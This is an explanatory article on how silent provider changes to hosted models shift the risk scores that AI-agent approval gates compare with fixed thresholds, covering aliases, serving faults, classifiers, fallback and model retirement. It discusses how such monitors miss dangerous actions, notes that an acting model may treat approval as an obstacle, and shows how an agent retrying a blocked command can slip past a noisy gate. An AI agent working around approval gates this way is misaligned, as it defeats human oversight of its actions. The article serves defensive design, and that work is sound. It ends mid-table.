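# Silent model updates by AI providers and the approval thresholds they invalidate

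## How a risk score and a threshold decide what an agent may do alone

A silent model update is a change in the behaviour of a hosted AI model that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Such a change can alter what software does when the software acts on a number the model outputs, as some approval gates for AI agents do. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending requests over a network. An approval gate is the software that decides which of these actions run immediately and which wait for a person. In some gates, a language model rates how dangerous each proposed action is, and the action runs if its rating is below a threshold that somebody chose by studying earlier ratings. When the provider changes the rating model, the ratings can shift while the threshold stays the same,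 and no error message appears.

Companies hand this job to models because people tire of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the gate in the company's coding agent, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic describes inattention as a real problem, though the figure could also reflect harmless actions. In August 2026 the company turned the gate on by default for several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions of Codex, the company's coding agent, stopped for a human roughly 200 times less often with a reviewing model than with manual approval.

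### From a proposed command to a decision

Take an invented case. A company runs a coding agent on its own software. A hosted model rates every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) from 0 to 100, and commands that score below 45 run without review. One pass through the gate goes like this:

1. The acting model, which does the coding, proposes a command, say one that deletes a folder of temporary files.
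2. The gate holds the command back and assembles a scoring prompt: the command, some recent context, and instructions on how to judge risk.
3. The gate sends this prompt to the scoring model, which returns a risk score. For the temporary folder the score is 12.
4. The gate compares 12 with the approval threshold, 45.
5. Because 12 is lower, the command runs. If the agent had proposed to overwrite the shared history of the main code branch, and the score had come back as 71, the gate would have escalated the command: stopped it and sent it to a human for approval.

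Only the second and third steps involve judgement. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) includes a scoring prompt of this kind. The scoring model receives the tool's name, a shortened version of its arguments and some extracted features, and it returns a risk level, a score between 0 and 1 and a reason. The prompt divides the scale into four bands, which are safe operations with minimal impact (up to 0.3), medium risk (up to 0.6), high risk (up to 0.85) and critical risk (above 0.85). These bands are rough, so whether a particular deletion scores 0.55 or 0.65 depends on the model. With a threshold of 0.6, that difference would determine whether the agent could make the deletion without approval.

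The comparison in the fourth step is a single line of code, and real products have contained it. In March 2026 a change to the Codex code, *Add guardian approval MVP*, introduced a reviewing agent that approved an action automatically only when it scored the action's risk below 80. The gate also "failed closed", meaning that the action did not go through if the reviewer timed out or returned malformed output. This rule catches a missing score but not a well-formed score that has drifted ten points. The threshold of 80 may no longer apply, since a month later *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) listed review fields with four risk levels, from low to critical, and no numeric score. A research design, *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), has two thresholds. The model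 estimates both the combined risk of the tools it plans to permit and its own uncertainty, and a human security officer reviews the request if either is too high.

### Tuning the threshold

Somebody has to pick the 45. The usual way is to collect actions from the past, label each one safe or dangerous, have the scoring model rate them all, and then try every possible threshold on the stored scores. Practitioners call this a sweep. Two rates describe how the gate does at a threshold θ:

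Missed-danger rate M(θ) = dangerous actions scoring below θ ÷ all dangerous actions

False-alarm rate F(θ) = safe actions scoring θ or more ÷ all safe actions

Much of the literature calls these two error rates the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Raising the threshold θ never lowers the false-negative rate and never raises the false-positive rate. So no threshold is best on both counts, and the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is.

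Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled commands, 900 safe and 100 dangerous, and the sweep gives the invented figures below. The last two columns show the weighted total of all errors, counting each missed dangerous command as 50 false alarms in the first column and as 10 in the second.

| Threshold | Missed-danger rate | False-alarm rate | Total cost at 50:1 | Total cost at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
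| 30 | 2% (2 of 100) | 30% (270 of 900) | 370 | 290 |
| 45 | 4% (4 of 100) | 12% (108 of 900) | 308 | 148 |
| 60 | 9% (9 of 100) | 3% (27 of 900) | 477 | 117 |

At 50:1 the company picks 45. At 10:1 it would pick 60, from exactly the same scores.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied this procedure to 125 coding-agent actions, with fixed rules scoring the clear cases and a language model scoring the rest from 0 to 100. Turan filled the set with hard cases, such as destructive commands in disguise and harmless ones that look alarming. The penalty was 50 for letting through an action that should never run, 5 for letting through one that merely needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm. With Haiku, the smaller of the two Anthropic models in the test, escalating everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan says that the 50 is a chosen value and that a milder ratio would change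 the result.

The labels also depend on who assigns them. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The reviewers were simulated, so the exact figure is weak evidence of how much real reviewers would disagree, but a company whose engineers disagree this much will get a different threshold depending on who labels the actions.

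How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, a blocked action goes back to the agent, which usually finds another route, and Anthropic brings in a human only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In the company's gate, by contrast, a person must review every false alarm, and reviewers tire. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, because the tired reviewer approved them. Escalating 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The simulation is still a reason not to treat a low threshold as the safe default.

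Dangerous examples from real use are hard to come by (Anthropic had 52). *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds from safe runs alone, by taking a high quantile of their scores. This controls the false-alarm rate directly, but the missed-danger rate has to be measured afterwards. The scorer is a small recurrent network, though the method would also work with a language model's scores. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) varies a single threshold on one trained guard and marks three settings: one that keeps needless questions to 5% or less, one that keeps missed questions to 5% or less, and one that minimises the sum of the two. Chen, Hu and Wang expect a health-records system and a personal scratchpad to need different settings.

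### What a score of 45 means

In the invented table, five dangerous commands and 81 safe ones score between the thresholds of 45 and 60. A command in that range is therefore dangerous about 6% of the time, so a score of 45 does not mean a 45% chance of harm.

If the score really were a probability, the company would not need the sweep at all. The costs alone would give the threshold, by a formula that Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, sets out:

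τ = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a missed danger + cost of a false alarm)

The formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%, at 10:1 and about 2% at 50:1. The table agrees once the scores are translated into observed rates. The band from 45 to 60 has an observed rate of 6%, so it should be escalated at 50:1 and allowed to run at 10:1. Anyone who took the formula's 2% and entered 2 as the gate's score threshold would escalate nearly everything.

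Developers turn scores into probabilities in a separate step, calibration, by comparing scores with outcomes on labelled examples and fitting a correction. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, did this for an agent monitor whose scorer is a simple statistical model. After the correction, the gap between predicted and observed rates of unsafe plans averaged 0.013, about 6.5 times smaller than before. They fitted the correction on 60 synthetic examples, so it might not hold for real traffic. Language models present a further complication. Vaughan, writing about tests of four deployed reviewing models, argues that their reported probabilities mix how likely a failure is with how much damage it would do, and so shift when the stated policy changes.

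An uncalibrated threshold can still work well as long as dangerous actions tend to score higher than safe ones and similar actions keep getting the scores they got during tuning. The second condition is more fragile because the scores depend on at least four things.

When Turan rated the same 125 actions with Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, the lowest-loss threshold moved from 0 to 10. Turan ran each model only once, and disagreement over the labels could account for the small difference in overall quality between them. Still, the change shows that a threshold found with one model cannot simply be reused with another.

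The prompt also affects the decision. Claude Code's gate gives yes-or-no answers rather than a numeric score, but it shows the effect clearly because it can run the same model twice with different instructions. The first pass tells the model to err on the side of blocking and to answer at once. If the model flags the action, a second pass changes only the final instruction, telling the model to reason carefully. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 8.5% after the first pass and 0.4% after both, on 10,000 real actions by its own staff. The missed-danger rate on the 52 real dangerous actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

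The third factor is the model's settings, including how much reasoning it may do before it answers and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Temperature made little difference in Turan's results, which were the same in aggregate at 0 and at 0.7. But even at 0, Anthropic's service did not return identical scores every time, so an action close to the threshold can fall on either side of it when nothing has changed.

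The last is the mix of actions. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous in daily use, compared with 100 in the company's labelled set. Both rates in the table stay the same, but with so few dangerous commands, false alarms account for most of the cost. At 50:1, the cost per 1,000 commands becomes about 139 at a threshold of 45 and 75 at a threshold of 60, so 45 is no longer the right choice. The rates can also change if the new actions are harder to judge. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Claude Code's gate missed 81% of the forbidden actions in that test, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%. The summary is second-hand, and some of those actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among actions of the type the classifier reviews.

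### Two models, and the names that call them

There is a good argument for keeping the acting model separate from the scoring model. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training pushes the acting model to finish the task, so it may come to treat an approval step as another obstacle. Their reviewer is a separate call to GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting.

If the scoring model changes, the same command may get a different score. A new acting model leaves each command's score unchanged, but the agent proposes a different mix of commands from the one the company used to tune its threshold. Sometimes one switch changes both models. The Codex reviewer of March 2026 used GPT-5.4 if the user's provider offered it, and otherwise used the acting model. Users without access to GPT-5.4 through their provider who switched to a newer coding model therefore changed the scoring model too, while the threshold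 stayed at 80.

The company in the example does not hold a copy of its scoring model. Its gate sends a prompt to the provider's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and gets text back. This limits what the gate can measure. Chen and colleagues read their guard's score from the probabilities it assigns to the words for "execute" and "ask", but they could not do this with the closed commercial models in their comparison because the APIs did not expose those probabilities. With such models, a gate has to ask for a number in the reply and use whatever number comes back.

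Each API request names a model. The name may identify a snapshot, which is a version that the provider says is fixed and whose identifier often contains a date. It may also be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. Pinning means calling a named snapshot instead of an alias. If the company ran its sweep through an alias, the 45 belongs to whichever snapshot the alias pointed to that day, and the company may have no record of which one.

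## What can change behind an unchanged model name

When the company's gate sends a command for rating, the provider runs several pieces of software before returning a score. The model name in the request specifies little beyond which weights (the numbers a model learns in training) the provider should use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what providers disclose about changes to models already in service. Besides the model itself, it lists the system around the model, including hidden instructions, safety filters and the choice of server, as well as differences between a provider's chatbot and its API. Any of these can alter the text from which the gate reads its score.

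### The target of an alias

When a provider points an alias to a different model, everything about the scoring can change at once, including what gets rated as risky and how the ratings are spread over the scale. The best threshold can then change too, as it did when Turan switched models.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name through the company's release notes and found ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that existing programs would continue to work. A gate with a threshold tuned on the first release would still have received a number for every request, but by the end those numbers would have come from the tenth release.

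OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias follows the model in ChatGPT. The company's *Changelog* lists four releases or updates of the snapshot behind it between 5 May and 6 August 2026. The company also changed how it chooses the model. Through June the alias followed ChatGPT's latest "Instant" model, but in August OpenAI described it as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, so a company that set an approval threshold for this alias would be going against its advice.

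A company has to check each model name in the provider's documentation, because the form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is fixed. `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` contains a version number, yet OpenAI changed what it pointed to on 16 March 2026, thirteen days after releasing it. An undated name can also be fixed. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic has used undated identifiers for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 models. But `claude-opus-4-5` is the short form of a dated name, `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

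Pinning a model version prevents this kind of change as long as the host keeps serving that version under the pinned name. Some hosts redirect old names to other models. Groq, which runs other developers' models on its own hardware, says in its documentation that it automatically redirects requests for older Llama identifiers to newer variants.

### The weights and other parts of the model

A pinned snapshot should keep the weights fixed. If a provider retrained a model under the same name, even to correct something unrelated such as its tone, the model's ratings of shell commands could also change, because the same weights produce both.

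The closest documented case involving a model name that looks pinned is small. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI updated the model's image encoder, which converts images into numbers the model can process, without changing the model's name. The company described the update as a fix for a small bug, said some uses might see better quality, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The update should not have affected a gate that rates typed commands, but it could have changed the scores of a gate that rates a computer-use agent's clicks if that gate sends screenshots to the scoring model.

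Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which implies that an active model may receive some. If an active model is a fixed snapshot, these updates are probably to the software around its weights.

### Numerical precision and serving software

The same weights can give different answers depending on how a provider does the arithmetic. Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually makes the model cheaper to run. The rounding introduces small errors, which pass through many layers before the model produces a score. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. The hosting company Together AI says it serves the model in a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose its precision. A company that moved its gate from one host to the other could keep the model name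 and still get different scores.

Providers also rewrite the software that runs the model. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that optimising its serving software had made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster, and that the model and its weights were unchanged. Some replies could still have changed, because a faster method can perform the same calculation in a different order and round intermediate results differently. OpenAI reported no change in behaviour, and there may have been none that mattered.

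Anthropic has described a case that did matter. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. Two of them arose in the software that picks the next token (a word or piece of a word). The subtler one developed like this:

1. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks at random among the likely ones.
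2. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic's models computed these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Parts of the calculation then disagreed about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether.
3. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024, when it happened at temperature 0, and added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code, believed it had solved the underlying problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

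Suppose the scoring model's most likely rating for a dangerous command is 71 and the next most likely is 38. If the fault drops the 71, the command runs. This is a deduction from the mechanism, because Anthropic described poorer replies in general and did not report on numeric ratings. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Pinning the model version did not protect against it, because the correct weights were loaded and the error occurred afterwards.

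The other token fault made rare tokens too likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in a reply to an English question. This fault would probably have produced unreadable output more often than a plausible but wrong score, and a gate that fails closed blocks the action when it can't read the output.

The repair was also a change, because Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method and warned that this could slightly alter which tokens the model could choose from. If a company had tuned its approval threshold during the faulty weeks, the repair could have changed its scores.

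Token selection changed again in 2026, this time deliberately, when Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act. By 3 November the watermark covered three models released months earlier, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a model normally uses a random number to choose between words that would do equally well, but the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. This leaves a pattern that Anthropic can later detect. Anthropic saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests, and the method doesn't affect choices where only one word is right.

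Risk scores are a difficult case for this method, because 42 and 48 may both be defensible when only 42 is below the threshold. Since a gate's reply format tends to put the same few words before every score, the watermark might favour the same number each time the scoring model gives two numbers similar probabilities. Nobody has reported such an effect, and it would matter only for actions that score close to the threshold, but pinning the model name does not rule it out.

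### Hidden instructions and safety classifiers

A provider can place instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of a customer's text. Adding an instruction to be more cautious would probably raise risk scores, much as the stricter instruction in Claude Code's first pass makes that gate block more. Outsiders cannot inspect these prompts, so they may not know when one changes.

Many providers also run safety classifiers, separate models that check requests and replies for misuse. These classifiers can differ between services that offer the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default. OpenAI's own API does not apply that filtering.

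On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, classifiers check every request and everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic says on its support site that it is still tuning the classifiers and that it considers how trustworthy an account is. So the same scoring prompt might be treated differently for two customers, or for one customer in different months.

This matters for a gate because a scoring prompt quotes the action being scored. If the agent proposes something that looks like an attack on another computer, the prompt looks suspicious too, so the classifiers are most likely to intervene on the actions that most need a score. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the customer then gets a normal response marked as a refusal, with no error. Software that checks only for errors will try to read a score that isn't there. A gate that fails closed will stop the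 action, but one that treats a missing score as 0 will let it run.

Classifiers can change substantially while the model's name stays the same. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology checks on Claude Fable 5, which it had released two months earlier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. If an agent orders laboratory supplies, one model could have rated its actions in July and another in September.

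Anthropic announced that change, but it did not tell users when another of Fable 5's safeguards was limiting the model's help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. By September its release notes listed "frontier_llm" among the refusal categories. Few approval gates would have fallen within that 0.03%, but the case shows that a provider can weaken a model's answers on chosen subjects while the responses look normal.

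Some customers leave the whole approval check to the provider. Anthropic says that since 10 September 2026, companies that run agents on its servers have been able to choose an `auto` setting, in which the server evaluates each action and then runs it, denies it or pauses for the customer's approval. These customers have no threshold of their own that could become outdated, but they also can't control when the evaluation changes. The service does report how it evaluated each action.

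### Routing and fallback to another model

Large providers run each model on many servers and choose one for each request. The remaining fault in Anthropic's postmortem occurred at this step. From 5 August 2025, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

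Those percentages understate what some customers experienced because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Anthropic did not measure scores, but suppose, for illustration, that those servers rated every command 10 points too low. The average score over all customers would fall by 0.08 points at 0.8% of traffic and by 1.6 points at 16%, while an agent stuck on a wrong server would have nearly all of its commands rated 10 points too low. Any sticky fault will affect some users much more than the average suggests.

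Fallback deliberately sends a request to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this works for Fable 5. The customer names up to three other models, and if Fable 5's classifiers decline a request, the service tries those models within the same call. Since July 2026, customers have also been able to leave the choice to Anthropic, which recommends a model for each category of refusal. This option is in effect another alias, because Anthropic decides which model it refers to.

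Requests that Opus 5.5 declines can go to the older Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, and those that Sonnet 5.5 declines can go to the older Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. The company that set its threshold at 45 may have tuned it entirely on Opus 5.5's scores, then apply it to Opus 4.8's scores for the most alarming commands. If Opus 4.8 tends to rate such commands lower, the extra errors will be dangerous commands that the company fails to catch.

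The company can detect fallback because the response names the model that answered, and a gate can reject a score from any model other than the one it was tuned for. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, already records which model served each reply, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Checking the name would not have revealed the misrouted requests of 2025, because Sonnet 4 did answer them and the name in the response was correct.

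### Default settings

Many models can reason at length before they reply, and a setting often called effort controls how much they reason. More reasoning can raise or lower a command's rating. It can raise the rating by revealing what a disguised command does, or lower it by showing that an alarming command only affects a test folder.

If the gate's request omits the effort setting, the provider's default applies. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted that effort now defaulted to medium. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 defaults to high and, if the customer has turned on adaptive thinking, reasons only when a request seems to need it. The same set of scores may then include quick ratings of plain-looking commands and considered ratings of complicated ones.

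The software that calls the model can have defaults too. All Things How (2026), a site that tracks software releases, lists a version of Claude Code from 7 April 2026 that raised the default effort from medium to high, with no change of model name needed, for business customers and others who pay through the API. If a company uses its own gate to review Claude Code's actions, this update would change the acting model, and so perhaps the mix of commands it issues.

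A company that pins a model snapshot can still get different outputs if the software it uses to call the model changes its default settings. The company can prevent this by sending every setting explicitly with each request, for as long as the provider accepts those settings.

### The end of temperature 0 at Anthropic

Many developers who want repeatable scores set the temperature to 0, which tells the model to take the most probable token each time. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its API that removed the temperature setting, along with `top_p` and `top_k`, which limit how many candidate tokens the model may choose from. Anthropic's *API versions* states that a request containing any of the three now returns an error for every model.

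An API version is separate from a model version and fixes the form of requests and replies. Customers specify it in each request. They can keep their temperature setting by staying on an earlier API version, but only with older models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors already reject any temperature other than the default, even under earlier API versions. Anthropic advises customers to omit such settings and steer the model through the prompt.

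The change may affect companies that did not choose it. On the same day, Anthropic released updated code libraries that request the new API version by default. Many programs use these libraries to call the API, so an engineer who installs the update as routine maintenance may find that every scoring request fails. That failure is at least easy to see, and a gate that fails closed will escalate everything until somebody fixes it.

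The obvious fix is to delete the temperature setting, but this can change decisions without raising another error. Suppose that, for one command, the scoring model assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 40, 30% to 48, and 10% to 60. At temperature 0 the score is always 40, so with a threshold of 45 the command always runs. If the model instead samples from those probabilities, the gate will escalate the same command 40% of the time. Taking the median of five scores reduces this only to about 32%.

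These effects may partly cancel across many commands, as they seem to have done in Turan's test, so deleting the setting won't necessarily ruin a gate's error rates. But if the company's stored scores date from temperature 0, the deletion means they no longer describe how the gate treats an individual command.

### Different scores with no update at all

Scores can vary even at temperature 0 because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Providers process several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect that order. The hardware can also differ. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on each, which is a looser standard than identical output.

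Tiny numerical differences can change the score when two candidates are almost tied. The 16-bit format that Anthropic described represents numbers between 0.25 and 0.5 in steps of 1/512, or about 0.002. If the model gives "42" a probability of 0.301 and "58" a probability of 0.300, both round to the same value, and an incidental detail of the software determines which score the gate receives. The command runs if the score is 42 and goes to a human if it is 58. Abraham and Bucknall therefore distinguish settings that reduce randomness, such as temperature 0, from true replay, which would also require a guarantee that the same snapshot is still in service.

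Unlike a lasting shift, such noise leaves the average unchanged. Suppose repeated scores for one command scatter around 41 with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average of 36 independent repeats will typically be within about 1 point of 41, both today and next month. If next month's average is 46, something has changed, and more repeats will only confirm it. A company that tunes its threshold on noisy scores has partly allowed for the noise, because the data it used to calculate its error rates already included the scatter, but it has not allowed for a shift.

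Noise in the scores can still do harm, particularly when the agent can retry a blocked command. Suppose a dangerous command scores below the threshold, and so runs, in 10% of attempts. If the agent can propose it up to three times and each score is independent, the chance that it runs is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A gate can avoid this problem by reusing its earlier decision when the agent proposes the same command again.

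### How much warning a company gets

A 10-point shift makes the threshold of 45 equally wrong whether the provider planned the change or caused it by mistake, but the company's chance to prepare differs.

| Change | When it took effect | When the provider published its account |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark on Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | By 3 November 2026 | 14 August 2026, at least in outline |
| Looser biology checks on Fable 5 | 7 August 2026 | The same day |
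| Faster serving software for GPT-5.2 | By 3 February 2026 | 3 February 2026 |
| Misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests | 5 August 2025 | 17 September 2025, 43 days later |

The watermark was the only change announced early enough for a company to plan ahead, though in August Anthropic said only that older models would follow over the coming months. With a same-day announcement, a company can know when to check its scores, if somebody there reads it.

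An announcement can also fail to identify the new model. OpenAI's dated entries for `chat-latest` describe the new target as the latest model in ChatGPT without giving it a fixed name, so these updates still seem to count as silent under the definition that Abraham and Bucknall use. A company that reads such an entry learns that its scoring model has changed, but it cannot record which model replaced the old one or go back to it.

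When a change is accidental, the provider may not know about it either. Anthropic began its investigation in late August 2025, about three weeks after the first misrouted requests, because user complaints had become frequent and persistent. Its own tests had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which a scoring model that returns a single number cannot do.

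## How long a model version can be held fixed

A pinned snapshot lasts until the provider retires it. Providers have usually retired the main commercial models of 2025 between 12 and 21 months after release. A company that pins its scoring model therefore knows it will have to replace the model, and roughly when.

### The promise behind a pinned snapshot

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other developers' models through its Azure cloud, promises in unusually explicit terms that the weights and API of a generally available model (one released for production use) are fixed. It also says that security patches to the software that runs the model don't affect its outputs. It makes no such promises for preview models, whose weights, software and request format may all change. Even for generally available models, the promise about outputs covers only security patches, not changes to the content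 filters or a faster way of doing the arithmetic.

Customers have to take such promises on trust. An API response may name the model that produced it, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that the provider fills in that name. They found no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a response match the system the provider evaluated.

Some model versions have no separate name that a customer can pin. Google Cloud offers "auto-updated aliases", which always point to the latest stable model. In May 2026 the alias `gemini-2.0-flash` pointed to `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, so a customer could call the numbered version instead. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the alias and the stable version were both named `gemini-2.5-pro`, so a customer could not tell from the name whether a later stable version would replace it.

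### From active to retired

While a snapshot is active, the provider supports it and recommends it for use. After the provider deprecates it, customers can still use it, but it usually has a retirement date and they should start moving to another model. After retirement, the provider no longer serves it.

Providers label these stages inconsistently. At Anthropic, a "legacy" model is one the company might deprecate later. In AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, a legacy model already has an end date. Microsoft's API labels a model "Deprecating" when its documentation calls it deprecated, and "Deprecated" when the documentation calls it retired. A script that treats "Deprecated" as an early warning would raise the alarm only after the gate had lost its scoring model.

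Providers also differ in how much warning they promise. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises advance notice of the exact date, but sets no minimum notice period. The table shows the terms as of November and December 2026 for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and as of May and June for Google and Microsoft.

| Service | Minimum notice | A call after retirement | Whose calendar applies |
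|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fails | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fails with a "not found" error | Anthropic's, except on clouds that partners operate |
| Google | No stated minimum | Fails, but an auto-updated alias moves to the latest stable model | Google's, with separate lists for the Gemini API and Google Cloud |
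| Microsoft Azure | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Standard deployments upgrade automatically unless the customer opts out; others fail | Azure's own |
| AWS Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Fails, with no automatic migration | Bedrock's own, except for GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms |

Cloud platforms set their own retirement dates, so one snapshot can have several. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, lists the same snapshot as available until 8 April 2027, 129 days later, with higher prices expected from January. Azure's dates can be later or earlier than the developer's. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-5 as available until 6 February 2027, 57 days after OpenAI's shutdown date, but GPT-4.1 only until 14 October 2026,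 three months before OpenAI's.

A company can sometimes gain a few months by moving its gate to another host. It still has to check its scores, since the new host may use different filters or numerical precision. It may also have to move early, because Bedrock doesn't accept new customers for a legacy model. Existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model, so a company that keeps its old scoring model in reserve has to keep sending it requests.

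### Notice periods and service lives

Many model identifiers contain a date close to the release, and the table measures service life from that date because release dates are not always easy to find. The exception is Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which Google gives the release date. The figures come from the schedules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Snapshot | Retirement date | Notice | Approximate service life |
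|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 15 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 June 2026 | Not listed | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | 21 months |

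Every model retirement Anthropic has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice, at or just above its 60-day minimum. It announced the retirement of Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026, exactly 60 days ahead. In the first half of 2025, it gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, about a year after release for its 2026 models, so customers have some idea of the timing before the formal notice.

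OpenAI usually gives longer notice, but not always as long as its policy requires. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later. Neither is a preview or one of the specialised variants OpenAI describes, so the policy's six-month minimum should apply. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't cite either for these models.

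Bedrock's schedule has a similar inconsistency. AWS says a model launched before September 2026 spends at least six months as legacy before its end date. But for several older Claude models in regions such as Mumbai and São Paulo, the listed legacy and end dates are only 31 to 43 days apart. AWS doesn't explain the difference.

Providers can also postpone these dates. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record an extension for the image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. Google announced the extension on 14 September, 18 days before the original date.

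Preview models are available for much less time. Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and shut it down on 9 March 2026, after 111 days. The retirement of a stable model can also push a customer onto a preview. In June 2026, Google's recommended replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The end of GPT-5's first snapshots

OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down the August 2025 snapshots of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on 11 December. The shutdown includes their undated names, so switching from `gpt-5-2025-08-07` to `gpt-5` would not keep a gate running.

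In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who used the pinned GPT-5 mini snapshot for large-scale classification asked whether the undated name would remain available. Another forum member replied that it was only a pointer to the dated model. The developer also worried that the recommended replacement, GPT-5.4 mini, cost more. An approval gate that scores every command also sends many short requests, so it would face the same price increase.

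The recommended replacement for GPT-5 changed during the notice period. The forum reply quoted OpenAI's recommendation as GPT-5.5. By August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that switched promptly would have tuned its threshold for a different model than a company that waited. Microsoft avoids some of this by naming the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, on the grounds that an earlier choice might no longer be the best model by then. This gives customers less time to test the replacement.

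### Changes forced on a gate built in 2025

Suppose a company built its gate in 2025, pinned the scoring model and changed it only when retirement required. On the last possible day it moved to the newest stable model in the same line or, for the GPT-4.5 preview, to OpenAI's recommended replacement. The schedules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then give these totals up to the end of January 2027:

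| First scoring model | Forced changes | Dates |
|---|---|---|
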